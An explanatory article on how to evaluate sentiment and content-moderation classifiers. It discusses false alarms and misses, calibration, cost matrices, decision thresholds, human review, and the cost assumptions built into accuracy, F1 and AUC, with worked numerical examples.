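# Reporting the cost of misclassification and fault tolerance in sentiment and content moderation classifiers

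## How classifiers make mistakes and what a cost of error is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. Companies use classifiers when they have more text than their staff could read, such as product reviews, emails or comments under a video. A *sentiment classifier* labels text by the attitude it expresses, such as favourable, neutral or unfavourable. A *moderation classifier* labels content as breaking or not breaking a rule, so that a platform can remove it, hide it, limit its spread or send it to a reviewer. Both make mistakes, and developers often summarise them with accuracy, the percentage of items that the classifier labelled correctly. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, although mistakes are rarely equal for the people they affect.

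Sentiment labels are familiar from online shops. In 2023 Amazon began adding a short AI-written paragraph to product pages. It opens with "Customers say" and is followed by clickable product features, such as picture quality or ease of installation. A green tick beside a feature means most of the feedback on it is favourable, an orange minus means most is unfavourable, and grey means neither side has a majority.

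On social platforms, a label can have more drastic consequences. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a paper from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes automated systems that decide essentially every eligible item within their scope, unless the law requires a human to decide. The staff who once decided cases now mostly measure how good the automated decisions are.

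### From a comment to a removal

For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label a random sample of tweets from one day in September 2022. One user had asked whether it was "the political scientist" who had called Ukrainians "subhumans". The annotators marked the tweet neutral because the user mentioned an insult without making one, but a hate speech model gave it a high score.

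Suppose the score was 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The platform must pick a *threshold*, the score above which it acts on the classifier's output. If the threshold is 0.8, the tweet gets the label "hateful" and the platform takes it down, but if the threshold is 0.9, the tweet stays up. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for new engineers, gives a similar example with two emails that score 0.99 and 0.51 for spam. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. Raising the threshold generally means fewer good emails in the spam folder and more spam in the inbox.

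The cost of an error depends on the action the platform takes, even when the tweet, score, threshold and label stay the same. If the platform sends flagged tweets to a moderator, the mistake takes up perhaps half a minute of the moderator's time. If it deletes them, the author loses a contribution to a conversation. If each deletion also counts towards a suspension, the author may lose the account.

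*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) treats predicting a class as acting as if the item belonged to it. The best action can therefore differ from the one that fits the most likely label. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent payment would cost it the whole sum, while refusing a legitimate one would only annoy a customer.

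The shop has an extra step between text and action, because the shopper sees a tally rather than the label on any single review. Suppose 100 reviews of a dog lead mention its strength and 60 of them praise it. One customer writes that she expected it to snap within a week and it hasn't, and the classifier labels this unfavourable. The tally falls to 59 and the green tick stays. Under a simple majority rule, it would take ten such errors, with none in the other direction, to lose the tick, but only one if the true count were 51.

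### The four outcomes, and two meanings of "positive"

A moderation classifier with yes-or-no output can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. A *true positive* is violating content that it flags, such as a hateful comment. A *true negative* is acceptable content that it leaves alone. A *false positive*, or *false alarm*, is acceptable content that it flags, like the tweet about the political scientist. A *false negative*, or *miss*, is violating content that it does not flag.

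False alarms often follow a pattern. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the AutoMod filter on the streaming site Twitch, found profanity in nearly 73% of the false alarms from one test set. This fits its authors' suspicion that the filter relies too heavily on swearing to identify hate.

The word "positive" has different meanings in content moderation and sentiment analysis, which causes confusion between people from the two fields. In moderation it means "flagged". Google defines the positive class as the class the developer is testing for, so a positive can be spam or malware. In sentiment work, and on Amazon's product pages, "positive" means "favourable". A moderation engineer who hears "false positive" thinks of a harmless comment taken down, while a market researcher may think of a complaint counted as praise. "False alarm" and "miss" are safer terms for moderation,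 and "favourable" and "unfavourable" for reviews. A sentiment classifier with three labels also doesn't fit the four outcomes. It has nine combinations of true class and label, six of them errors, and labelling praise as neutral is presumably a smaller error than labelling it as a complaint.

Whether a decision counts as an error also depends on the rule used to judge it, so a published count of false alarms means little without that rule. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly define "wrong" as inconsistent with the platform's own written policy, which may itself be a bad policy. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) shows how much the choice of rule matters. Under one of its criteria, content is unsafe only if sensitive expressions are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant, so flagging a passing mention of violence is a false alarm.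 Under another, blocking a request that mentions a harmful procedure is also a false alarm, though the paper acknowledges that many real platforms might reasonably block it.

### Why 98% accuracy can mean nothing

Evaluators use the four counts to calculate rates, each with a different denominator. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that the classifier was right to flag. *Recall* is the share of violating items that it caught. *Prevalence* is the share of all items that actually belong to the class, which depends on the platform and not on the classifier.

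The table uses invented figures for 10,000 comments, of which 200, or 2%, are hateful.

| | Flags nothing | Cautious system | Eager system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, flagged (true positives) | 0 | 120 | 160 |
| Hateful, not flagged (misses) | 200 | 80 | 40 |
| Acceptable, flagged (false alarms) | 0 | 120 | 260 |
| Acceptable, not flagged (true negatives) | 9,800 | 9,680 | 9,540 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 98% | 97% |
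| Precision | undefined | 50% | 38% |
| Recall | 0% | 60% | 80% |

A system that does nothing is 98% accurate. The cautious system is also 98% accurate, although it removes 120 hateful comments and silences 120 people who broke no rule. The eager system catches the most hate but has the lowest accuracy.

Tonneau and colleagues found hate speech in fewer than 2% of tweets in every language and country they sampled, with an average of 0.7% and a range from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. At the average rate, a classifier that flags nothing is 99.3% accurate. Because imbalance can inflate accuracy in this way, *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024) recommends reporting every accuracy figure alongside that of the best system that ignores the input. In its example, a classifier with 90% accuracy on data where 95% of the items belong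 to one class makes twice as many errors as a system that always guesses that class.

Low prevalence also lets the same false alarms look trivial or alarming, depending on the denominator. The cautious system wrongly removes 1.2% of all comments, yet half of what it removes is acceptable. Meta has published figures of both sorts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything that users produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so that roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. The periods differ, but the two statements are quite compatible. A user whose post has just disappeared will care about the second figure. (And 0.1% of a hundred billion posts is still a hundred million.)

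### Calibration

All of these rates depend on the threshold, and choosing it sensibly requires knowing what a score means. Scores are *calibrated* when they match observed frequencies; for example, about 80% of the comments that score about 0.8 are hateful. Without calibration, a score of 0.8 only gives a comment's position in a ranking, though the ranking may still be good. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, an old and simple family, tend to give estimates too close to 0 or 1 while mostly putting examples in the right order.

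Calibration matters most where a platform uses *abstention*, passing an item to a person instead of deciding automatically. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models, Jev and Laya, that take instructions in plain language and return a choice with a probability. They measured how much content a platform could handle automatically if it accepted only choices with a stated confidence of at least 0.8, and how often those choices would be right. Jev's confidence was useful for picking out items for review in several settings, though it was not consistently calibrated. Laya's was less useful for telling its errors from its correct answers.

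A classifier can also be well calibrated but useless. In the table's example, 2% of the comments are hateful, so a program that gives every comment a score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot distinguish hateful comments from the rest. Ferrer and colleagues make this point against developers who cite calibration figures as proof that a system is reliable.

### Putting a cost on each outcome

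A *cost matrix* is a table that assigns a cost to each combination of true class and decision. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) defines each entry as the cost of classifying an example of class *i* as class *j*, a definition that works for both three sentiment labels and two moderation labels. Costs don't have to be measured in money; Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness.

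He also shows that multiplying every entry by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every entry, does not change which decisions are best. For moderation, if correct decisions cost nothing, only one number is left to choose, the *cost ratio* λ, which is the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm. If one false alarm costs one unit and λ = 1, the system in the table that flags nothing has a total cost of 200, the cautious system 200, and the eager system 300. With λ = 5, the totals are 1,000, 520 and 460, so the eager system goes from worst to best. Dividing each total by 10,000 gives the *expected cost* per comment.

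With λ = 1, each total is the number of errors. Ferrer and colleagues therefore treat the error rate, and so accuracy, as a special case of expected cost in which all errors cost the same. An evaluator who reports only accuracy has chosen that cost matrix, usually without defending it. The choice also affects the threshold, because when scores are calibrated, a short formula based on the costs gives the threshold that minimizes expected cost.

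Cost matrices are easy to get wrong. Elkan gives the example of a well-known German credit dataset whose published matrix charges 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. The two entries for refusal should be equal, because a bank that refuses a loan has the same cash flow whoever the applicant was. Elkan checks this with four customers, one for each entry in the matrix. The bank gains 1 from the repaid loan and loses 5 on the default, for a net loss of 4. If all four had borrowed and repaid, it would have gained 4. The true difference is 8, but the matrix gives 6 because it counts forgone profit as a cost without measuring the other entries from the same baseline. A moderation team makes the same mistake if it measures the harm of a miss against the comment never having been written, and the harm of a false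 alarm against the comment staying up.

### Perception errors, harmful errors and fault tolerance

A *perception error* is a misclassification that only changes what someone believes about a product, person or topic. A *harmful error* is a misclassification that leaves someone worse off, for example by silencing them or exposing them to abuse. A mistaken belief can also lead to a loss, so telling the two apart in practice requires checking what the belief leads to.

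Perception errors can change people's opinions of a product. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people descriptions, reviews and Amazon-style AI summaries of four products, among them a camera and a dog leash. They reversed the opinions in real summaries to make matched versions, so that a fast autofocus became a slow one. Participants' attitudes and stated willingness to buy generally moved in the direction of the summary, and unfavourable summaries moved them more than favourable ones. However, a fully reversed summary is about the worst error a sentiment classifier could cause. Participants were also choosing for an imaginary friend with no money at stake, so the experiment is good evidence that opinions changed but weaker evidence that purchases would.

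It helps to ask who bears the harm of an error. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal et al., 2024) graded the risk of language tasks by the severity and likelihood of each possible hazard, both for the people who act on a model's output and for the people the decision concerns. In the shop, the shopper acts and the decision concerns the seller. On the platform, the company acts, and the decision concerns both the author of a comment and the person attacked in it.

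A classifier's *fault tolerance* is the kind and amount of error that someone has judged acceptable for a stated use, together with the reasons for that judgement. Engineers use the phrase differently. *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* (2015) describes it as ensuring that a service fulfils the system's function despite faults, meaning defects in hardware or software. An aircraft computer that keeps running after one of its processors fails is fault tolerant in this sense. A moderation service that never goes down is too, even if it wrongly deletes thousands of comments a day.

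The two senses are connected in practice. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* advises engineers to treat a machine-learned model as an unreliable component and to design the rest of the system around its inevitable mistakes. For instance, a quick appeal lowers the cost of a false alarm, and so affects how many false alarms a platform can justify.

Agarwal and colleagues use a simple form of tolerance that they call a declared error budget, equal to one minus the target precision. A budget of 3% on a million removals allows 30,000 wrongful ones. The budget covers only false alarms and does not include a reason for the limit. A fuller statement for English-language comments under the hate speech rule, with invented figures, might allow at most 3% of automatic removals to be wrong, because commenters can appeal and have a comment restored within a day. It might also allow the classifier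 to miss at most 20% of hateful comments, because users can report those and a moderator will see the report within an hour.

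## Pricing every error and reporting one expected cost

When a platform sets a threshold for removing comments automatically, it in effect decides how many wrongful removals it will accept to catch one more hateful comment. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, recommends making that decision first. The evaluator writes down what each error costs in the intended use, derives the threshold from those costs, and reports the expected cost per item.

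Ferrer and colleagues strongly recommend expected cost for all classification tasks. In their view, a metric should measure what the user gains or loses from the system. Developers should therefore choose the metric before considering models or datasets, and should not change it after seeing the results without a very good reason. Choosing the metric first also makes it harder to compute several and emphasize the one that makes the new model look best.

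### From costs to a threshold

The underlying rule, as Elkan states it, is to pick the decision with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives a comment a probability *p* of being hateful. Removing it is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so removal has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm. Leaving it up has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. Removal is cheaper when

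*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Since λ is C_FN divided by C_FP, the threshold is also 1/(1 + λ). If the two errors are equally bad, the platform should remove anything more likely hateful than not. The threshold drops to 0.2 if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and rises to 0.8 if the reverse is true. The formula can also be used to work out the cost ratio implied by an existing threshold. A platform that deletes only comments scoring above 0.8 is treating one wrongful removal as equal to four missed comments. If its managers disagree with that ratio, they should change the threshold or check the calibration.

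This version assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. Elkan's general version replaces each cost with the extra cost of being wrong about that kind of item. It works only if the wrong decision always costs more than the right one. If removing a harmless comment cost no more than leaving it up, the best policy would be to remove every comment without classifying it.

The same rule applies to three sentiment labels. Suppose a review has a 45% chance of being favourable, a 15% chance of being neutral and a 40% chance of being unfavourable. Confusing favourable with unfavourable, in either direction, costs 2, and any error involving the neutral label costs 1. The label "favourable" then has an expected cost of 0.15 × 1 + 0.40 × 2 = 0.95, "unfavourable" costs 1.05, and "neutral" costs 0.85. Neutral has the lowest expected cost even though it is the least likely label.

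Costs can also differ from item to item. In Elkan's card-payment example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs the bank $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud exceeds about 40%, but a $1,000 payment if the chance exceeds about 4%. In moderation, audience size could affect the threshold as the payment amount does here. A threat posted to a million followers would justify a lower threshold for removal than the same threat under a video with nine views.

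Prevalence affects *p*, although it does not appear in the formula. Developers often train on balanced data, in which half the examples are hateful, and the resulting probabilities are right only for a platform where half the comments are hateful. Elkan proves a formula for correcting them. If such a classifier gives a comment a score of 0.8, and only 2% of the platform's comments are hateful, the true probability is about 7.5%. The correction assumes that both hateful and acceptable comments on the platform resemble those in the training data, which is a strong assumption where slang changes quickly.

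### Two classifiers and a break-even point

Consider 100,000 comments, of which 2% are harmful. Classifier A misses 20% of the harmful comments and falsely flags 1% of the acceptable ones. Classifier B misses 10% but falsely flags 3%. The costs below are in units of one false alarm.

| | No classifier | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 2,000 | 400 | 200 |
| False alarms | 0 | 980 | 2,940 |
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
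| Total cost, λ = 1 | 2,000 | 1,380 | 3,140 |
| Total cost, λ = 5 | 10,000 | 2,980 | 3,940 |
| Total cost, λ = 20 | 40,000 | 8,980 | 6,940 |

B produces 200 fewer misses than A but 1,960 more false alarms, so it has the lower expected cost only if a miss costs more than 1,960/200 = 9.8 times as much as a false alarm.

That break-even point depends heavily on prevalence. If 10% of the comments are harmful, A makes 2,000 misses and 900 false alarms, while B makes 1,000 misses and 2,700 false alarms. B now prevents 1,000 misses for 1,800 extra false alarms, so the break-even λ falls to 1.8. At 0.7%, the average that Tonneau and colleagues found for hate speech on Twitter, it rises to about 28. With π for prevalence, the general formula is

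break-even λ = ((1 − π)/π) × (B's extra false-alarm rate ÷ B's reduction in miss rate).

Neither classifier changed between these cases. A team that bought B for a forum full of abuse could make things worse by installing it on a quiet one, even if B performs as advertised.

The example also confirms the threshold formula. Suppose A and B are one classifier at two thresholds. Lowering the threshold from A's to B's flags another 2,160 comments, of which 200, or 9.3%, are harmful. At λ = 9.8, the formula gives a threshold of 1/10.8, which is also 9.3%, and flagging the extra comments leaves the expected cost unchanged.

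A total of 6,940 is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022), which makes the same case for expected cost at greater length, divides a classifier's expected cost by that of the best system that ignores its input. In the example, that system flags nothing. At λ = 1, the *normalised* expected cost is 0.69 for A and 1.57 for B. A figure above 1 means that users would be better off without the classifier, so B should not be used at those costs. At λ = 20, the figures are 0.22 for A and 0.17 for B, so both classifiers are well worth using.

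### What accuracy, F1 and AUC assume about costs

Accuracy fixes λ at 1, and at 2% prevalence it ranks A above B. *Balanced accuracy*, a common remedy for rare classes, averages the classifier's accuracy on harmful items with its accuracy on acceptable items. Ferrer shows that this is also an expected cost, with the cost of each error inversely proportional to the frequency of the item's true class. At 2% prevalence that makes λ equal to 49, and B scores higher, 93.5% to 89.5%. An evaluator who switches from accuracy to balanced accuracy to "correct for imbalance" therefore treats a miss as 49 times as costly as a false positive, probably without asking anyone whether that ratio is right.

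*F1*, another popular measure, combines precision and recall in one score between 0 and 1. It too has a cost hidden inside it. Ferrer's algebra reduces to

F1 = 1 − (misses + false alarms) / (harmful items + flagged items).

The fraction's numerator is the equal-cost error count, and its denominator grows with the number of items the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly. So if two classifiers make the same number of errors, the one that flags more items gets the higher F1. Ferrer illustrates this with 1,000 items, 100 of them in the target class, and three systems that each make 90 errors. The system whose errors are all false alarms has an F1 of 0.69, the one with 45 errors of each kind has 0.55, and the one whose errors are all misses has 0.18.

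An evaluator who cares more about misses may like that order. Ferrer replies that such an evaluator should raise the cost of a miss and say so. In her examples, F1 tracks an expected cost with λ = 2 more closely than one with λ = 1, at least among the better systems. Few people who report F1 could name the cost ratio it implies, and that ratio isn't constant. F1 also changes with prevalence, so comparing it across datasets can mislead. Classifier A scores 0.70 at 2% prevalence and 0.85 at 10%, with the same miss and false-alarm rates. Expected cost changes with prevalence too, but the evaluator can measure the two error rates on any suitable test set and then calculate the cost at the prevalence of the platform where the classifier will run.

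*AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a classifier ranks items. The curve plots the share of harmful items caught against the share of acceptable items flagged at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Ferrer and colleagues object that users experience only the threshold the platform picked. A classifier with an excellent AUC can still delete thousands of harmless comments if that threshold is badly chosen.

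A second objection is that AUC contains hidden assumptions about costs. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) builds on a result by the statistician David Hand. For a calibrated classifier, AUC amounts to an average of expected costs over many cost ratios, and the classifier's own scores determine how much weight each ratio gets. The weights can therefore differ between two classifiers on the same test. A hate speech model is trained to predict which comments are hateful, not how bad it is to miss one, so there is no good reason for its scores to set these weights.

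Flores and colleagues distinguish independent decisions from decisions that share a fixed budget. If a moderation team can read exactly 500 comments a day, the worst comments need to be at the top of the queue, so ranking measures are suitable. AUC, one such measure, fits when the size of the budget varies or is unknown. It fits badly when the platform can delete as many comments as it likes, because each deletion is then an independent decision.

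Researchers seldom match the metric to the setting. Flores and colleagues used a language model to search 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among papers with a yes-or-no classifier, about 56% reported accuracy at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and 61% did at FAccT, which is devoted to fairness, accountability and transparency. At CHIL, a health conference, 79% reported AUC and 34% reported accuracy. Accuracy treats every error alike, yet the fairness conference relied on it most. People checked only a handful of the papers, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but a second, stronger model found the same preferences.

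### What happens when prevalence and costs vary

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) applied this approach to language models working as moderators. The benchmark takes about 200 items from each of seven existing safety datasets, and roughly half the items from each are harmful. The items include prompts written to provoke needless refusals, disguised attempts to extract harmful answers, and hostile statements about minority groups that contain no slurs. Each model had to decide whether to flag each item and state its confidence.

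Hu tested six general-purpose open-weight models, four "guard" models built for moderation, and three reference models. The general-purpose models are relatively small and date from 2023 to 2025, so their error rates don't indicate how well the best models of late 2026 perform. They varied widely in their balance of false alarms and misses. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the benign items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. The guard models raised fewer false alarms on average, but two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 35% and 50% of harmful items, respectively.

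To compare the general-purpose models, Hu used the formula

*R* = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss,

where FA is the share of benign items flagged and Miss is the share of harmful items not flagged. *R* is the expected cost per item, in units of one false alarm. The model with the lowest *R* changes with π and λ. Qwen2.5-32B, with a false-alarm rate of 18.6% and a miss rate of 8.7%, is cheapest when the two errors have equal weight, and across most of the range. OLMo takes over when harmful content is rare, at 5% or less, unless misses are much more costly than false alarms. Gemma-2-9B, which misses slightly less than Qwen and flags a good deal more, wins only when harmful content is both common and costly to miss. With λ = 10, its published rates imply that more than about 42% of all items would have to be harmful.

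Hu's comparison leaves out the option of using no model and flagging nothing, and including it changes the result. At π = 5% and λ = 1, the expected cost per item is 0.12 for OLMo, 0.18 for Qwen and only 0.05 for flagging nothing. At the same prevalence, OLMo beats Qwen only when λ is below about 3.7, and beats flagging nothing only when λ is above about 4.1. The two ranges don't overlap at this or any other prevalence, so OLMo, judged by its average error rates, never has the lowest expected cost. It does well in Hu's comparison when harm is rare because it comes closest to flagging nothing.

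These calculations apply error rates from a deliberately difficult test to an ordinary platform. Most real comments are easier to classify than prompts designed to trip a filter, so real false-alarm rates would probably be lower, and the models more useful, than calculated here. The error rates also depend on small details of the set-up, and so does any expected cost based on them, even one reported to three decimal places. Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". In 4 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, all involving Gemma or OLMo, a model that had mostly flagged too much then mostly flagged too little, or the reverse.

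### Letting a person decide

So far the platform has had two options, but most platforms can also pass an item to a moderator. Expected cost can include this third option because the list of decisions does not have to match the list of classes. In Ferrer's example, a doctor with a brain scan can operate, send the patient home or order more tests.

Let V_right be the value of a correct automatic decision, V_wrong the value of an incorrect one (usually negative), and V_r the value of sending the item to a person. If the machine's confidence *c* is calibrated, deciding automatically is worth *c* × V_right + (1 − *c*) × V_wrong on average. That beats human review when

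*c* > (V_r − V_wrong) / (V_right − V_wrong).

Suppose a correct automatic decision is worth 1, a wrong one −9, and human review 0. The classifier should decide only when its decision is at least 90% likely to be correct. If review is worth 0.5, because the moderators are quick and usually right, the threshold rises to 95%.

When false alarms and misses have different costs, the platform needs two cut-offs. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a miss 4 and a review 0.1, and the reviewer is always right. If *p* is the probability that a comment breaks the rules, automatic removal has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, which is lower than the cost of review when *p* is above 0.9. Leaving the comment up has an expected cost of 4*p*, which is lower than the cost of review when *p* is below 0.025. Moderators review everything in between. With these costs, a removal threshold of 0.9 is right because moderators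 review those comments, but it would be far too high if the platform ignored everything below it.

Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*, turn this reasoning into a metric. They set the value of review at 0, a correct automatic decision at 1 and a wrong one at −*k*, which makes the confidence threshold *k*/(*k* + 1). The value of a classifier per item is then

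*V* = (1 − ρ) × (α − *k*(1 − α)),

where ρ is the share of items that it hands over and α is its accuracy on the rest. For instance, a classifier that hands over 30% and gets 90% of the rest right is worth 0.35 per item at *k* = 4. At *k* = 10 it is worth −0.07, so the platform would do better to give everything to people.

Sayin and colleagues tested older models on hateful tweets, clickbait and Amazon reviews. For hate speech they compared two published models with almost identical F1 scores, 0.626 and 0.621. At *k* = 4 the first was worth 0.36 per tweet and the second −0.21. Someone choosing by F1 would have seen no reason to prefer either. (Accuracy did separate them, at 82% and 73%.)

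Even the order of the models changed for the reviews. The table gives the results for book reviews. The leaderboard model had the best published results on that task among those the researchers considered, and SieBERT is a language model specialised for sentiment.

| Model | Accuracy | Value, *k* = 1 | Value, *k* = 4 | Value, *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 70.4% | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
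| Leaderboard model | 74.2% | 0.48 | −0.16 | −0.87 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned | 80.6% | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SieBERT | 82.6% | 0.65 | 0.14 | −0.55 |

SieBERT is the most accurate model, but at *k* = 8 it is worth less than logistic regression, probably because it is overconfident. At that value of *k*, a model's prediction should be used only when its confidence is at least 89%. An overconfident model can assign 99% confidence to a wrong prediction, which then passes the threshold.

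Much of this damage can be repaired by recalibrating the models. Sayin and colleagues used *temperature scaling*, which adjusts all of a model's confidence scores with a single number fitted on separate data and leaves its labels unchanged. At *k* = 8, the leaderboard model's value on book reviews rose from −0.87 to 0 because it now passed every review to people. Negative values almost disappeared across the tests, though which model was best still depended on *k*. The published comparison does not include a recalibrated SieBERT, so SieBERT's poor result is stronger evidence that models need calibration than that SieBERT is a poor model.

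Calibration matters less if a platform reviews a fixed share of items instead of using a fixed confidence threshold. Hu found that temperature scaling cut the general-purpose models' calibration error to between about a third and a sixth of its original level, but could not change which items had the lowest confidence scores. Sending the least confident half to a reviewer cut the error rate on the rest from 14% to 4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo. Rescaling OLMo's scores cannot fix this, because its most confident predictions were often wrong.

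Expected cost can select the wrong classifier if the cost matrix omits a decision available to the platform, even when the other entries are chosen carefully. Sayin and colleagues calculated expected cost in the usual way, with different costs for misses and false alarms but no option to abstain and send an item for review. On DVD reviews, with misses ten times as costly as false alarms, the model with the lowest expected cost had a negative value once that option was available, while logistic regression had a positive one.

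They are less convincing when they equate accuracy with *k* = 0, where mistakes are harmless. Value equals accuracy at *k* = 0, but accuracy also ranks two-class models in the same order as value at *k* = 1, because such models then never hand anything over and their value is twice their accuracy minus 1. Accuracy is a misleading measure when an error does more harm than a correct decision does good. That is probably the normal case, since Sayin and colleagues had yet to meet a product manager who gave the two equal weight.

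### When nobody knows the costs

An evaluator who doesn't know what a missed insult costs can report results over a range of λ. In the example with 2% prevalence, A has the lower expected cost at every λ below 9.8, so a team member who thinks a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm and another who thinks it is eight times as bad can both choose A. Switching to another metric wouldn't avoid the question of what a miss costs, because other metrics also have costs built in.

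Some developers cannot give even a range of costs because they don't know how their customers will use the model. For them, Ferrer and colleagues recommend *proper scoring rules*, which grade the probabilities themselves. One is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Let *c* be the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs, so that *c* = 1/(1 + λ). Up to a constant factor, the Brier score is the expected cost averaged over every *c* from 0 to 1, assuming that the user sets the best threshold for each.

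Averaging over every *c* includes ratios that nobody would defend, so Flores and colleagues average only over a chosen interval. Their procedure moves any score outside the interval to the nearest endpoint, computes the Brier score, and subtracts the Brier score that perfect predictions would get after the same treatment. They tested it on breast cancer risk, where the recommended threshold for preventive treatment with the drug tamoxifen varies from 1.66% to 3%, or a λ between about 32 and 59. Of the four models they compared, the one they tuned to a 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.042 against 0.026 for the others, but the lowest expected cost over the range that doctors dispute.

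The reply fails when the break-even point falls inside the range. Suppose the team can agree only that λ is between 1 and 49. A has the lower cost below 9.8 and B above it, so the range does not settle the choice. Averaging does not settle it either, because there is more than one way to weight the range evenly. If every λ from 1 to 49 counts equally, and a false alarm always costs one unit, the average λ is 25 and B has a much lower total cost, 7,940 against 10,980. If every *c* from 0.02 to 0.5 counts equally, as in the method of Flores and colleagues, the interval is the same but half of the weight falls on λ below 2.8, and A has the lower cost. Somebody still has to decide which cost ratios deserve more weight, perhaps after surveying the people affected.

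For the averaging method, Flores and colleagues also assume that acting costs the same whether or not the person has the condition. This assumption suits medicine better than moderation. A drug has roughly the same price and side effects either way, but deleting a comment wrongs an author who broke no rule and does no comparable wrong to one who made a threat. A platform can still calculate the expected cost at any single λ, but averages across different ratios lose their clear meaning. For moderation it is therefore safer to publish the whole curve, or Hu's grid of prevalence and cost ratio, than a single number.

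A range of λ still weights all misses equally and all false alarms equally. At λ = 5, a missed death threat and a missed schoolyard insult each count as much as five wrongful removals. A larger cost matrix can give threats and insults separate rows, but each new row needs another cost that nobody has measured. And if silencing one person and exposing another to abuse have no common unit, as some critics hold, then no value of λ is correct.

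## Reporting each kind of error separately and setting limits

An expected cost adds up losses that fall on different people. At 2% prevalence and λ = 9.8, classifiers A and B have the same expected cost, although B removes 1,960 more acceptable comments and A leaves up 200 more harmful ones. Someone who sets a spam filter on her own inbox bears both kinds of error and can decide how to weigh them. On a platform, a person whose joke is removed doesn't benefit when someone else is spared a threat, and whoever sets λ may never experience either loss.

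The losses also differ in kind. A wrongful removal takes away a say in a conversation, which an appeal can sometimes restore. A threat frightens its target, and deleting it the next day doesn't undo that. Some critics conclude that the two harms are *incommensurable*, meaning that no common unit measures both. Suppose a moderator can't say whether ten wrongful removals are worse than one missed threat. If she hesitated because the two were exactly equal, an eleventh removal would settle the matter, but it usually doesn't. (Plain ignorance of the costs could leave her just as stuck, so the test is only suggestive.)

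Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, attribute the practice of combining errors to two assumptions. These are that a single number can capture all of an outcome's effects on a person, and that the numbers for different people are on the same scale and can be averaged. They cite a fairness paper that expresses the cost of detaining someone in units of crime prevented. They expect such conversions to serve under-represented groups worst, because errors may affect those groups differently and few of their members are on the teams that make the conversions.

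*Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) makes a weaker claim about medical screening, that it is hard to put a precise cost on some consequences of a wrong diagnosis, such as anxiety and pain. An evaluator with an imprecise cost can still report results over a range of λ, but one who thinks that no such cost exists has to report something else.

### What evaluations leave out

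Hutchinson and colleagues read 200 papers published between 2017 and 2021 at leading conferences on language processing and computer vision. Of these, 195 evaluated a model. Accuracy or error rate was reported in 76, and F1 or an equivalent overlap measure in 74. Only 31 reported statistical significance, and 26 gave any error bars. Most (175) tested the model on data from the same source as its training data, while 53 used other data (some did both). Few broke their results down, and none analysed fairness. The sample is old and covers much more than text classifiers, but the newer survey by Flores and colleagues also found that accuracy was widely used.

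Hutchinson and colleagues advise evaluators to report false positives and false negatives separately if their harms can't be compared on a common scale, and to weight each appropriately if they can. With more than two labels, evaluators should publish the full table of true against predicted classes before anyone assigns costs to the errors.

Separate reporting may produce only a partial ranking. A classifier that misses 25% of harmful comments and flags 4% of acceptable ones is worse than A and B on both counts, so a platform can reject it without deciding how to weigh one kind of error against the other. The rates alone don't determine whether A, which misses more, is better than B, which flags more, so someone has to choose and take responsibility for the choice.

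### Similar accuracy, opposite errors

*Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) shows how much information a single score can leave out. The study relabelled 2,030 memes from a widely used hate speech benchmark, separating *incivility* (a rude or dismissive tone) from *intolerance* (content that attacks groups or pluralism). Of these memes, 13% were rude but tolerant, and 6% were polite but intolerant.

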